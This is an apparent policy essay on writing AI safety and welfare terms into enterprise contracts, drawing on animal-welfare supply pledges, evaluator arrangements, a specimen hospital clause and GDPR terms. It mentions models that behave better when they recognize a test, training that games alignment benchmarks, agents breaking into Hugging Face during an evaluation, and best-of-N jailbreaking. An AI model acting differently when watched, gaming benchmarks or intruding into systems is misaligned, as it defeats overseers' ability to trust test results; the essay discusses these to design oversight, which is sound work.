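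State laws clearly did much to increase cage-free egg sales. Kroger and Target sell only cage-free eggs in the states that require it, but kept selling caged eggs elsewhere after promising to stop. Bollard and Buckland estimate that Walmart, Kroger, Target and several other companies that fell behind on their pledges were still at least 25% cage-free, but concede that this may be mainly because of state laws.

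Even the broken pledges may have helped. Brian Earnest, an economist at the agricultural lender CoBank, told Agri-Pulse that commitments from retailers like Walmart and Kroger were driving the growth in cage-free eggs. Neither company met its target, but producers had to decide what to build years before anyone knew that. When Bollard asked makers of hen housing about their sales in 2024, almost all said they had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. A producer who has paid for a cage-free barn is unlikely to switch back to cages if a retailer abandons its pledge.

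Laws can also be delayed. In 2025, Nevada delayed its ban on caged eggs by 120 days, Arizona delayed its ban by seven years, and the US agriculture secretary pressed Congress to abolish all the state sales bans.

From these three cases, I think purchase terms deserve most of the credit for the slaughterhouse audits, where a campaign had pushed McDonald's to act but the law hadn't changed. Campaigns, purchase terms and sales bans all supported the move to cage-free eggs, which made large but uneven progress. The switch to slower-growing chickens had campaigns and pledges but few firm orders, and it has mostly failed so far.

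### The lawsuit over Costco's chickens

Lawsuits over the pledges seem to be rare. The best-known case about a retailer's chickens, *Smith v. Vachris*, didn't depend on a pledge or a supply contract. It was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf. Two Costco shareholders, Krystil Smith and Tyler Lobdell, filed it in Washington state on June 13, 2022, according to WATTAgNet's *Shareholders hit Costco with animal abuse lawsuit* (2022).

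Costco opened a $450 million chicken plant in Nebraska in 2019 to keep down the cost of its $4.99 rotisserie chickens, Business Insider reported. After an undercover investigation, shareholders alleged that Costco's birds grew so fast that many couldn't stand up or reach food and water. Their lawyers at Legal Impact for Chickens argued that Costco's executives had made the company break the livestock-neglect laws of Nebraska and Iowa. Directors owe their company a duty not to knowingly lead it into breaking the law, so the shareholders could try to enforce animal-protection laws they couldn't have enforced for the chickens directly.

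The shareholders lost. According to their lawyers, the court agreed that the board knew how Costco treated the animals but wasn't persuaded that the treatment broke the neglect laws. The court left them the option of formally demanding that the board act, and Legal Impact for Chickens sent that demand.

Costco is also one of the retailers that kept their cage-free egg pledges. Its pledge covered only laying hens, so it did not help the birds Costco sells as rotisserie chicken.

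Nobody could bring the same suit for an AI model today, because no neglect law covers models. A similar suit over AI safety is easier to imagine, because California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks. Shareholders could argue that directors who knowingly ignored their company's framework had broken their duty to the company. Outsiders would find it harder to sue over the supply terms, as workers at Walmart's suppliers found in *Doe v. Wal-Mart*.

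### What carries over to AI

Grandin's scoring method would suit safety terms well. An auditor could give a model a hundred dangerous requests and count how many it helps with. The lab could run the same test every week, much as plant managers began to audit themselves, and both sides would know the pass mark in advance. Deciding what a failure must lead to is harder, and the contract's trigger clause would have to specify it.

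Welfare is different, because animal welfare has indicators that people accept. In AVMA's *Assessing the state of the cattle slaughter industry*, Grandin said of her audits that nobody needed research to know that shooting an animal five times was unacceptable. One study linked mooing to stress hormones, and in another, 98% of the cattle that vocalized had just had an obviously bad experience, such as a failed stun or a slip. There is no such evidence behind a model's complaints, and the pattern in *The Pain Axis* is far from accepted as a sign of suffering.

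Until then, welfare terms could follow the electric prod item on Grandin's list. Auditors count how often workers use the prod, without having to judge how much each shock hurts. A contract could similarly record whether a customer had switched off a model's ability to end abusive conversations, or how long the customer left the model in them.

Outside audits should carry over to AI too, but it would be hard to make them reflect ordinary behavior. In 1996 workers at one plant paralyzed bulls with an electric prod in front of Grandin, even though they knew she was doing a government survey. They no longer saw anything wrong with it, so they didn't hide it. A plant that knows the pass marks, however, has a reason to behave better on the day of the audit, and an AI model that recognizes a test may do the same. An auditor of AI would need tests that the lab and the model can't recognize, as well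 as records of real use, which customers may be unwilling to share.

The auditors also have to be independent of the supplier. The restaurants mostly sent their own food-safety staff, who already visited the plants. In the early 2000s the industry set up a body to train and certify welfare auditors, according to *Methods to Prevent Future Severe Animal Welfare Problems Caused by COVID-19*. A hospital that buys access to Claude has no equivalent staff and would have to hire an auditor or share the cost of one with other hospitals.

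The biggest difference between McDonald's and an AI customer is bargaining power. McDonald's could drop a plant and still buy from dozens of others, while the plant would have lost a huge customer. An AI customer chooses among a handful of leading labs and may have built its software around one of them. If a mid-sized insurer threatened to leave over a safety finding, Anthropic or OpenAI would have little to lose. The Pentagon was a big enough customer to have power over Anthropic, but it used that power to get rid of restrictions.

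Customers could make up for some of this by acting together. Wendy's and Burger King used the same scoring system as McDonald's, so a plant that failed one audit had reason to worry about losing all three customers. A group of banks or hospitals could likewise agree on one test and refuse to buy any model that fails it, though they should get advice on competition law first.

A cloud company is in an even better position. AWS could require each lab to pass an outside audit before it lists that lab's models on Bedrock, which would be much like McDonald's list of approved suppliers. However, Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and makes its own models, so it would be judging both its own investment and its competitors.

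Cost also affected which changes suppliers made. Slaughterhouses passed their audits by fixing stunners and moving lamps, but the switch to slower-growing chickens stalled because it was expensive. A lab might readily agree to let a model end abusive conversations or to publish its test results. Withdrawing its most profitable model would cost far more, and a customer who wants that promise should expect to pay for it.

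AI safeguards are also much easier to undo than changes to a barn. Once a producer has torn out the cages, the hens benefit for years even if the buyer loses interest. A lab can remove a filter in an afternoon, so a customer who wants it to stay needs a contract that requires it for the full term, and someone who keeps checking that it is still in place.

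## Writing a trigger and the duty that follows

A hospital that wants an AI lab to promise to withdraw a dangerous model needs a contract that specifies what event triggers the duty, who decides whether that event has happened, and what the lab must then do. The hospital also has to keep treating patients in the meantime. The labs' standard terms offer little to copy, so drafters can look to the triggers and evaluators that labs have accepted elsewhere.

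### Choosing the trigger

| Trigger | Clarity | Ease of manipulation | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident | High, if the contract defines it well | The lab can hide it or dispute the cause | Acts only after something goes wrong |
| A test threshold | High | The lab can train for the test, and the model may recognize it | Fast, since tests can run every month |
| An outside body's finding | Depends on the question put to it | Harder, but the lab controls access | Weeks or months |
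| The lab's own judgement | Low | Easy | Immediate |

Incidents are clear triggers because they are visible, but by the time one happens, someone may have been hurt. A contract's definition of an incident can also miss the most worrying cases. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it tests models for deceptive behavior and wants earlier access to them, but the point seems right. If a contract covers only harm caused by "the model supplied to the customer", a break-in by an unreleased model won't count, even if the customer's next model comes from the same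 training. A better definition would include incidents involving closely related models.

A test can catch a fault before it hurts anyone, and both sides know the pass mark in advance, as the slaughterhouses did under Grandin's scoring. But Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that labs report. She added that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A threshold therefore works best for narrow behavior that someone can count, such as unsafe answers to questions about symptoms, and would work very badly for a broad condition such as "the model is no longer aligned."

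The lab's own judgement is the fastest trigger and draws on the most information. Anthropic already uses something like it for the capability thresholds in its safety framework. A contract that borrows one of these thresholds must also specify the version of the framework. Problems arise in cases close to the threshold.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is an early warning that AI is speeding up AI research. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models,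 read the private version and calculated that one of the indicators implied a figure of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

When the measurement is rough and the true value is close to the limit, whoever decides can honestly choose either answer, and a lab with a product to sell will be tempted to say the limit hasn't been reached. To guard against this, a drafter can set the trigger lower, at 1.5 for a danger that begins at 2, or provide that the trigger is presumed to have occurred unless the lab can show that it hasn't.

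The best arrangement is probably to let the lab make a change whenever it is worried, and to require one when its model fails the test or an agreed incident occurs, even if the lab thinks the change is unnecessary.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

The most valuable trigger that any AI lab is known to have signed was the achievement of artificial general intelligence (AGI), not a safety test result. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. AGI meant "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI.

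TechRadar described the original clause as a rather vague trigger that OpenAI alone could pull. Microsoft took a remarkable risk in accepting it, because OpenAI stood to gain from pulling the trigger and Microsoft would have had little basis for a challenge. The definition left unclear how much work counted as "most" and how many humans the system had to beat.

A 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold. According to documents that The Information obtained, and that Willison quotes at second hand, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

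A profit figure is much easier to check than a comparison with human workers, but it measures something else. A system could outperform most people and still make little money because rivals sold equally good ones cheaply. The profit figure also left room for judgement, because someone would have had to decide whether a system that had earned $10 billion had the *ability* to earn $100 billion. People drafting safety triggers face the same temptation to pick whatever is easy to count, and should ask whether the count could stay low while the danger rises.

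In October 2025 the companies changed who decides. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. A great deal depended on the panel's answer:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
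- Its rights to models and products would last through 2032, even after AGI.

OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own. But as OpenAI described the process, it still had to declare AGI before the panel had anything to verify. Microsoft could accept that because OpenAI had a reason to make the declaration. Under a safety clause, a lab has a reason not to, because it loses sales by declaring its own model dangerous. If only the lab can start the process, the experts may never meet, so the customer or the evaluator needs the right to start it too. A safety clause should also specify who chooses the experts and how long they have to decide, which OpenAI's announcement didn't explain.

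The panel apparently never decided anything. In February 2026 the two companies said the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment under which Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license through 2032 and OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from those words that the AGI clause was dead. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported another revision in July, but Microsoft had already given up its exclusive license in April.

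Microsoft and OpenAI thus replaced a disputed scientific question with dates and a cap. That is a sensible way to decide when payments stop, but it doesn't work for safety, because nobody knows in advance when a model will turn out to be dangerous. A drafter can still make less depend on one yes-or-no answer. A lab has less reason to fight an adverse finding that costs it a few days of one customer's fees than one that ends the whole contract.

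### Who decides

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on every leading lab to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. The agreements that followed show how much evaluators' independence a lab will accept in writing, although they weren't drafted for customers.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees have company equipment, desks, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

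That last power mattered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

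Redaction on this scale seriously hinders anyone trying to check METR's reasoning. It matters less for a contract, because the hospital mainly needs to know whether the model failed. A lab can let an evaluator report this without revealing its training methods. The clause should therefore prohibit redacting the result or the uses it affects.

OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as the four assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the fullest terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw written reasoning. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and controls what its report says. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's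 board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That limit is worth copying in a customer contract, but another of Apollo's terms could cause trouble there. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally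 attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer's informal warning therefore couldn't serve as the finding, though Apollo might use it to decide where to look.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz was glad that credible evaluators got any access, but agreed that the pilot didn't meet Altman's commitment. Customers are better off having access written into the contract, because a promise on social media may be narrowed before it becomes an agreement.

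Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole arrangement. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works out of a research center that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges thinks an accountant that close to a client would probably have to step aside. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

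A contract can partly address the ties between evaluators and the lab by requiring evaluators to disclose conflicts and barring them from holding shares in the lab, but it can't prevent friendships in a small field. Revocation is easier to deal with, because the clause can treat the lab's decision to end the evaluator's access as a failed test. Anthropic could still end METR's access, but it would then owe the customer the same changes as if METR had found a fault.

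The duty should start when the evaluator tells the lab the result. If it started at publication, the lab could delay it by disputing redactions. A two-year enterprise agreement will also outlast a six-week pilot, so the contract needs an evaluator who has agreed to do this particular job and a way to choose a replacement.

### A welfare trigger that leaves consciousness open

No one knows how to count a model's bad experiences the way an evaluator can count unsafe answers. If a clause took effect "when evidence shows that the model is conscious", an arbitrator would have to choose between theories that experts disagree about. The customer would normally have to prove its case, so the lab would almost always win.

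A procedural trigger avoids this. US environmental law makes federal agencies study and publish the likely effects of major projects before approving them, but doesn't force them to pick the least harmful option. A welfare term can similarly require that an outside assessor examine the model, and that the lab publish the assessment and respond publicly to any recommendation in it by a set date. An arbitrator can check whether each step happened on time. A lab that thinks its models feel nothing could sign the term without contradicting itself.

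The lab could still reject every recommendation, so a customer who wants more will have to negotiate for a specific change, such as letting the model end abusive conversations. But a lab that must give its reasons publicly will find a poorly justified refusal embarrassing, particularly if the change was easy to make. The clause can also require the lab to carry out any recommendation it hasn't answered in time.

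An assessor who is friendly to the lab is a bigger danger, because an assessor who never recommends anything never triggers the duty. The protections that evaluators negotiated for safety work would help, as would giving the customer a right to reject the lab's choice of assessor. The cost to the lab should be modest. Anthropic, for example, already ran a preliminary welfare assessment before releasing Claude Opus 4.

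### What the lab must do

| Duty | When it fits | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | The evidence is weak, or the customer can manage the risk itself | Nothing directly, though it may have to add checks |
| Restrict | Only some users or uses are dangerous | Those uses |
| Reroute to another model | The lab can recognize the dangerous requests | Some quality on those requests |
| Suspend | The lab may be able to fix the fault | The service, for a while |
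| Withdraw | It can't | The model, permanently |

Anthropic used two of the middle options in spring 2026. In April it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to the launch partners of Project Glasswing for defensive security work, and then to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes the safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

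Neither change came from a customer's contract, and Anthropic made both at launch, before any customer had built on the models. Changing a model that a hospital already relies on is harder. Still, a lab that has restricted one model and rerouted requests from another can't easily claim that such duties are impractical.

Restriction works well when the danger depends on who is using the model. Anthropic lets cybersecurity professionals apply for access to capabilities that it blocks for others, and a contract could include a similar exception so that a bank's security team keeps its access when criminals are blocked.

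Rerouting requests to another model disrupts customers the least, but they may not notice the switch. A nurse who has learned to trust one model's advice should know when a weaker one is answering, so the contract should require a visible label. It should also require the substitute to pass the same test, since an older model from the same lab may share the fault.

Rerouting requires a filter that can identify the affected requests, such as those about hacking. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, any real request might get a bad answer, so a filter has no particular kind of request to look for. The lab should then suspend the model only for uses where a bad answer could do serious harm.

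Drafters sometimes forget to say how a suspension ends. A lab that alone decides when it has fixed the fault can switch the model back on the next morning, but the customer may wait forever if nobody is assigned that decision. Requiring a fresh test by the evaluator and setting a date after which the customer can leave solves both problems.

### Keeping the customer running

A hospital can't safely lose its triage tool without warning, so the clause can give it a few days to switch over, with staff reviewing every answer until then. Before signing, the hospital should also choose a fallback model and test it on the hospital's own work. A model from a different lab is safer because it is less likely to share the fault, and a service like Bedrock makes switching easier. The fallback only helps if the hospital keeps it working, so it would be sensible to rehearse the switch twice a year.

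Many enterprise agreements include an uptime guarantee, under which the lab compensates the customer if the service is available for less than a stated share of the month. A guarantee of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A safety suspension of several days would far exceed that, and the lab would have to pay compensation for doing what the safety clause required. The contract should therefore exclude safety suspensions from the uptime calculation, but only when the lab has followed the agreed steps. Otherwise the lab could avoid paying for an ordinary outage by calling it a safety measure.

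The customer still shouldn't pay for a service it didn't receive, so a fee credit should return the part of the fee that covers the suspended use. A much larger credit would give the lab a reason to avoid looking for faults, while no credit would give the customer a reason to oppose every suspension. Any minimum spend the customer has committed to should fall by the amount of the credit. A customer that has guaranteed uptime to its own users needs the same exclusion in its contracts with them.

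### A specimen clause

The following clause is for a hospital group that uses a lab's model to sort patients by urgency and write letters. The parties, sums, periods and test results are invented.

The contract first defines an Agreed Test, which the Evaluator runs every month. The Evaluator gives the Model 1,000 patient cases, each in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like the hospital's real traffic. The Model fails if its answers to the realistic version are unsafe at least two percentage points more often than its answers to the obvious test. It also fails if more than 5% of its answers to the realistic version are unsafe, because otherwise a model that gave unsafe answers equally often in both versions would pass.

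A sound model could fail by chance. If about 2% of its answers to each version were unsafe, a two-point gap would appear in roughly one test in a thousand, which is about a 1% risk over a year of monthly testing. Setting the trigger at a smaller gap would catch subtler faults but cause more false alarms.

1. A safety trigger occurs when the Evaluator tells the Lab that the Model has failed the Agreed Test, when the Lab itself finds such a failure, or when the Lab ends the Evaluator's access without a replacement that the Customer accepts.
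2. The Lab shall notify the Customer within 24 hours of a safety trigger. Within 72 hours of the trigger, it shall suspend the Model for patient triage and offer the Fallback Model, if that model has passed the Agreed Test.
3. The suspension ends when the Evaluator confirms that the Model has passed a new Agreed Test. If the suspension lasts more than 60 days, the Customer may terminate and recover its prepaid fees.
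4. The Lab shall credit the Customer with the monthly fee, multiplied by the suspended share of the Customer's use and by the suspended share of the month. Average use over the previous three months determines the share of use. The Customer shall pay the list price for the Fallback Model.
5. A suspension that complies with paragraph 2 does not count against the uptime guarantee.
6. Once a year the Lab shall publish an assessment of the Model's possible welfare by an independent assessor whom the Customer accepts. If the assessor recommends a change to the Customer's use of the Model, the Lab shall publish a reasoned answer within 60 days. The Lab shall carry out any recommendation that it accepts or does not answer in time. If the Lab publishes no assessment, the Customer may terminate and recover its prepaid fees.
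7. Paragraph 6 never requires a change that would delay safety testing, monitoring or a suspension, or put a patient at risk.

Paragraph 1 includes failures the lab discovers on its own, so that the lab can't keep quiet about them until the next monthly test. A lab could respond by not looking for failures, so the Evaluator tests on a fixed schedule.

### One suspension, worked through

The hospital group pays $250,000 a month, and triage makes up 40% of its use. On April 4 the Evaluator reports that 1.9% of the Model's answers were unsafe when the cases looked like a test and 4.6% when they looked real. The 2.7-point gap means the Model has failed, even though both rates are under the 5% limit.

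The lab notifies the hospital on April 5 and suspends triage from the start of April 7, while letter-writing continues. The Evaluator passes a corrected version on April 18, and triage resumes the next morning after a 12-day suspension.

The triage share of the monthly fee is 40% of $250,000, or $100,000. The suspension lasted 12 of April's 30 days, so the credit is 12/30 of $100,000, or $40,000. If the hospital spent $15,000 on the Fallback Model, it would still pay $25,000 less in total than the full fee. The $25,000 might not cover the wages of the extra nurses it called in, and the hospital would have to claim damages to recover those wages.

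If the lab had suspended the whole model, the credit would have been $100,000. The formula therefore gives the lab an incentive to keep a suspension narrow, which the hospital usually wants too. The same incentive could lead the lab to leave a risky use running, so paragraph 2 specifies triage instead of letting the lab choose which uses to suspend.

The welfare paragraph might apply in June, if an assessor recommends letting the Model end abusive conversations on the hospital's patient chat line. The lab could meet its duty by publishing a refusal in July, explaining that an abusive patient may also be having a stroke. If the assessor recommended the same change for the billing chat line and the lab did not answer within the 60 days, the lab would have to make the change there.

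## What data processing agreements can and cannot carry

Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires a contract whenever one organization handles personal data on behalf of another. If a European hospital sends patient records to an AI lab, the contract must cover what the lab does with them. The hospital is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the lab is the processor, which follows the hospital's instructions. If the lab hires a cloud company to store the records, that company is a sub-processor.

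Corporate lawyers have negotiated data processing agreements since the GDPR took effect in 2018, so a hospital's lawyers would recognize a safety term that worked the same way. But these agreements protect the people whose data an AI lab handles, and they barely cover how the lab's model behaves.

### The mandatory terms

The compliance site AuditFront lists the clauses that Article 28 makes mandatory. Most of them have an obvious safety counterpart.

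| GDPR requirement | Anthropic's standard addendum | Possible safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the controller's documented instructions | The contract itself counts as instructions | Run only the model version the customer approved |
| Get approval for sub-processors | General approval, with 15 days to object to a new one | Let the customer object to a new model |
| Keep the data secure | Updates may not materially reduce overall security | Updates may not materially weaken the safeguards |
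| Report breaches without undue delay | Within 48 hours | Report safety events as quickly |
| Allow audits | Once a year at the customer's expense, or sooner if there are signs of non-compliance | Let an evaluator test the model on similar terms |
| Delete or return the data afterwards | Within 30 days, with exceptions | Little to copy |

Anthropic also promises to tell the customer promptly if it can no longer meet its data protection obligations, and the customer may then take reasonable steps to stop any unauthorized processing. A similar safety promise would require a lab to warn customers when it had to cut back its testing, before anyone found a fault.

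The GDPR also requires a processor to impose the same data protection obligations on its sub-processors, and the processor remains liable to the controller if they fail to meet them. Safety terms usually don't include these requirements. Even under the GDPR, the controller doesn't have to read every contract in the chain. The European Data Protection Board advises controllers to decide case by case whether they need to see one, in an opinion posted on the Romanian regulator's website, dataprotection.ro.

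### Notice and objection

The most useful procedure to copy is the one for new sub-processors. According to The Art of Service's summary of the rule, a processor with general approval must tell the controller about any planned addition or replacement so that the controller can object. The GDPR doesn't specify what happens after an objection, so the contract has to specify it.

Anthropic's data processing addendum gives customers a fairly weak right to object to a new sub-processor. The customer must object within 15 days, on reasonable privacy or security grounds, or it is deemed to consent. The two sides then "work together in good faith" on a solution, but the addendum doesn't let the customer block the sub-processor or end the contract because of it. Anthropic must give reasonable notice before the sub-processor gets access, but this could be less than 15 days, so access might start while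 the customer is still deciding whether to object. Legiscope, another compliance site, recommends agreeing on enough time to object before the change takes effect.

BRYTER, a software company, offers Claude as one of several models in its product. Under its *Addendum Claude*, if a customer objects to Anthropic as a sub-processor, BRYTER may switch off the Claude models for that customer, who can keep using the product's other models. The customer can't use the objection to get out of the main contract. Both sides therefore know what will happen if the customer objects, and the customer doesn't have to choose between accepting Claude and replacing its software.

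A safety term could use the same steps when a lab plans to replace a model or loosen a filter. The lab would tell the customer about the change and its test results 30 days in advance. A customer who objected could stay on the old version for six months, switch to another model, or leave with a refund.

Like a frozen usage policy, this procedure needs an exception for urgent fixes. The lab should be able to act at once and explain afterwards, if the change only tightens safeguards. Such a change could still break something the customer relies on, so the customer should keep its right to leave.

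### Reporting incidents

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a processor to tell the controller about a personal data breach without undue delay. The controller must then notify the regulator, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Anthropic promises to notify customers within 48 hours of becoming aware of a breach, to investigate, and to describe the likely consequences and what it is doing about them.

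Anthropic's notice doesn't count as an admission of fault. A safety term should include the same provision, because a lab has a reason to delay a warning until it is certain if it fears the warning will be used as evidence against it.

The definition of a breach would need rewriting, though. In Anthropic's addendum, it means a failure of Anthropic's security that exposes, alters or destroys customers' personal data. If a model tells patients with chest pain to stay at home, Anthropic's security has not failed and the data is intact, so Anthropic owes no notice under this clause. Even an agent that emails a patient's file to the wrong address may fall outside the definition, because the fault could lie in the model's judgement rather than in Anthropic's security.

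### Personal data only

A hospital can get a little safety information through the existing agreement. Anthropic must give reasonable help with a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to people that the GDPR requires before some high-risk uses of their data. A hospital planning to use Claude for triage would probably need one, and it could reasonably ask how often the model makes mistakes. But Anthropic only has to help assess its own processing of the data, and nothing obliges it to withdraw the model if the answers are bad. The hospital should also check the addendum's schedule, which says "None" under special categories of personal data, a group that includes health data.

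The GDPR offers the model even less, because it protects only living people. A conversation in which a user torments Claude is personal data if it identifies the user, so the rights in it belong to the user.

### When the processor becomes a controller

A lab has to review conversations, manually or automatically, to find misuse or signs of distress in the model, and this can change its legal role. According to Data Protection Hub's *Processor (Article 28 GDPR)*, a processor doesn't determine the purposes or essential means of the processing. Under Article 28(10), a processor that does determine them becomes a controller for that processing.

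A lab can be a data controller and a data processor at once. In the 2026 privacy policy that ConductAtlas archives, Anthropic describes itself as a controller when it operates its commercial products and gives customers access to them. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* excludes data that the company processes on behalf of commercial customers, who are the controllers of that data.

Misuse detection could serve the customer's purposes or the lab's own. The addendum lists maintaining the "quality, security, and integrity" of the service among the purposes of processing, and it allows Anthropic to keep data after the contract ends if necessary to combat harmful use. A bank whose employee's login has been stolen would want the lab to notice. But regulators look at who actually makes the decisions, whatever the contract calls the parties. If the lab insists on the monitoring, sets the retention period,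 chooses who may read the results, and does so partly to protect strangers from cyberattacks, the purpose looks at least partly like its own.

Looking for signs of distress is a clearer case. Suppose Anthropic searched a bank's customer service chats for conversations that Claude seemed to find distressing. The bank didn't ask for this search and doesn't need it to answer customers' questions. Anthropic would probably be a controller if its real aim was to learn whether Claude has welfare. It could argue, though, that the search is a quality check because distress makes the answers worse.

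Controllers may do such research, but they take on more duties. Anthropic would need its own legal basis, most likely a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion, and it would have to inform the people in the chats and respond to their requests. The bank would also need a legal basis for disclosing data to another controller. Data Protection Hub notes that disclosure to a processor gets privileged treatment, which the bank would lose. For a hospital's records, the stricter rules on health data might prohibit the research.

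The addendum allows the parties to agree on further purposes, so a customer that cares about AI welfare could instruct the lab to run the search. This works best if the customer itself sets the questions and receives the results. If the two sides decide together, they are probably joint controllers and must agree on who does what. An easier option is for the customer to count how often the model ends a conversation and send the lab only monthly totals. The lab can also study its own simulations, which needn't contain anyone's personal data.

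### Zero data retention

The main attraction of zero data retention is confidentiality, since nobody can leak, subpoena or misread a record that doesn't exist. The lack of records also prevents the lab from going back to look for a pattern.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its business API customers for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs may include prompts, answers and the results of automated classifiers. Approved customers can choose zero data retention or "Modified Abuse Monitoring". Both keep nearly all content out of these logs, but Modified Abuse Monitoring lets customers use features that store data. Customers who choose either option become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

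Eligible Anthropic customers can still have zero data retention for most Claude models, but Covered Models have a 30-day minimum retention period by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) promises that, by default, Anthropic staff can't read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

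Best-of-N jailbreaking is one kind of misuse that Anthropic hopes to catch with the retained data. The attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If a filter misses 1% of them and the misses are independent, an attacker who tries 300 versions has about a 95% chance of at least one success. A system that checks each request in isolation cannot detect that the requests are related.

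OpenAI accepts the same argument. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes one of its policy heads, who gave the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, asks about remote access or which security tools can detect an intrusion. An honest administrator could ask either question.

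In August, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented a monitoring system designed to let OpenAI keep offering zero retention. But OpenAI's terms still let it make a model ineligible for zero retention for specific customers, with advance written notice. OpenAI may then store all of those customers' content in encrypted logs that people can't read unless the law requires it. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it may instead keep only the content its classifiers flag and let people review that content. A customer that relies on zero retention should negotiate how much notice it gets and what it may do if it objects.

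### Why some customers held back

The day after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the retention rule. Microsoft sells Fable 5 through its own cloud. The worry was that Anthropic would end up with customer data and confidential information, and Windows Central noted that a safety investigation could expose flagged material to Anthropic, which is in some ways Microsoft's rival.

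By September, Nvidia, Palantir and others had restricted their use of advanced models too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which cites The Information. Some companies feared that the labs would train on their intellectual property. The companies also found it hard to learn what metadata the labs collect about how customers use their services.

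Customers have less reason to object to training than to retention, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms already rule out training on their data by default. Retention creates problems even if the lab keeps every promise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that when another vendor starts holding data, businesses have to notify all of their own customers and update those contracts. Some also have strict rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports. Courts can also extend retention. OpenAI removes API content from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data, and in 2025 a judge hearing The New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered it to preserve records it would otherwise have deleted.

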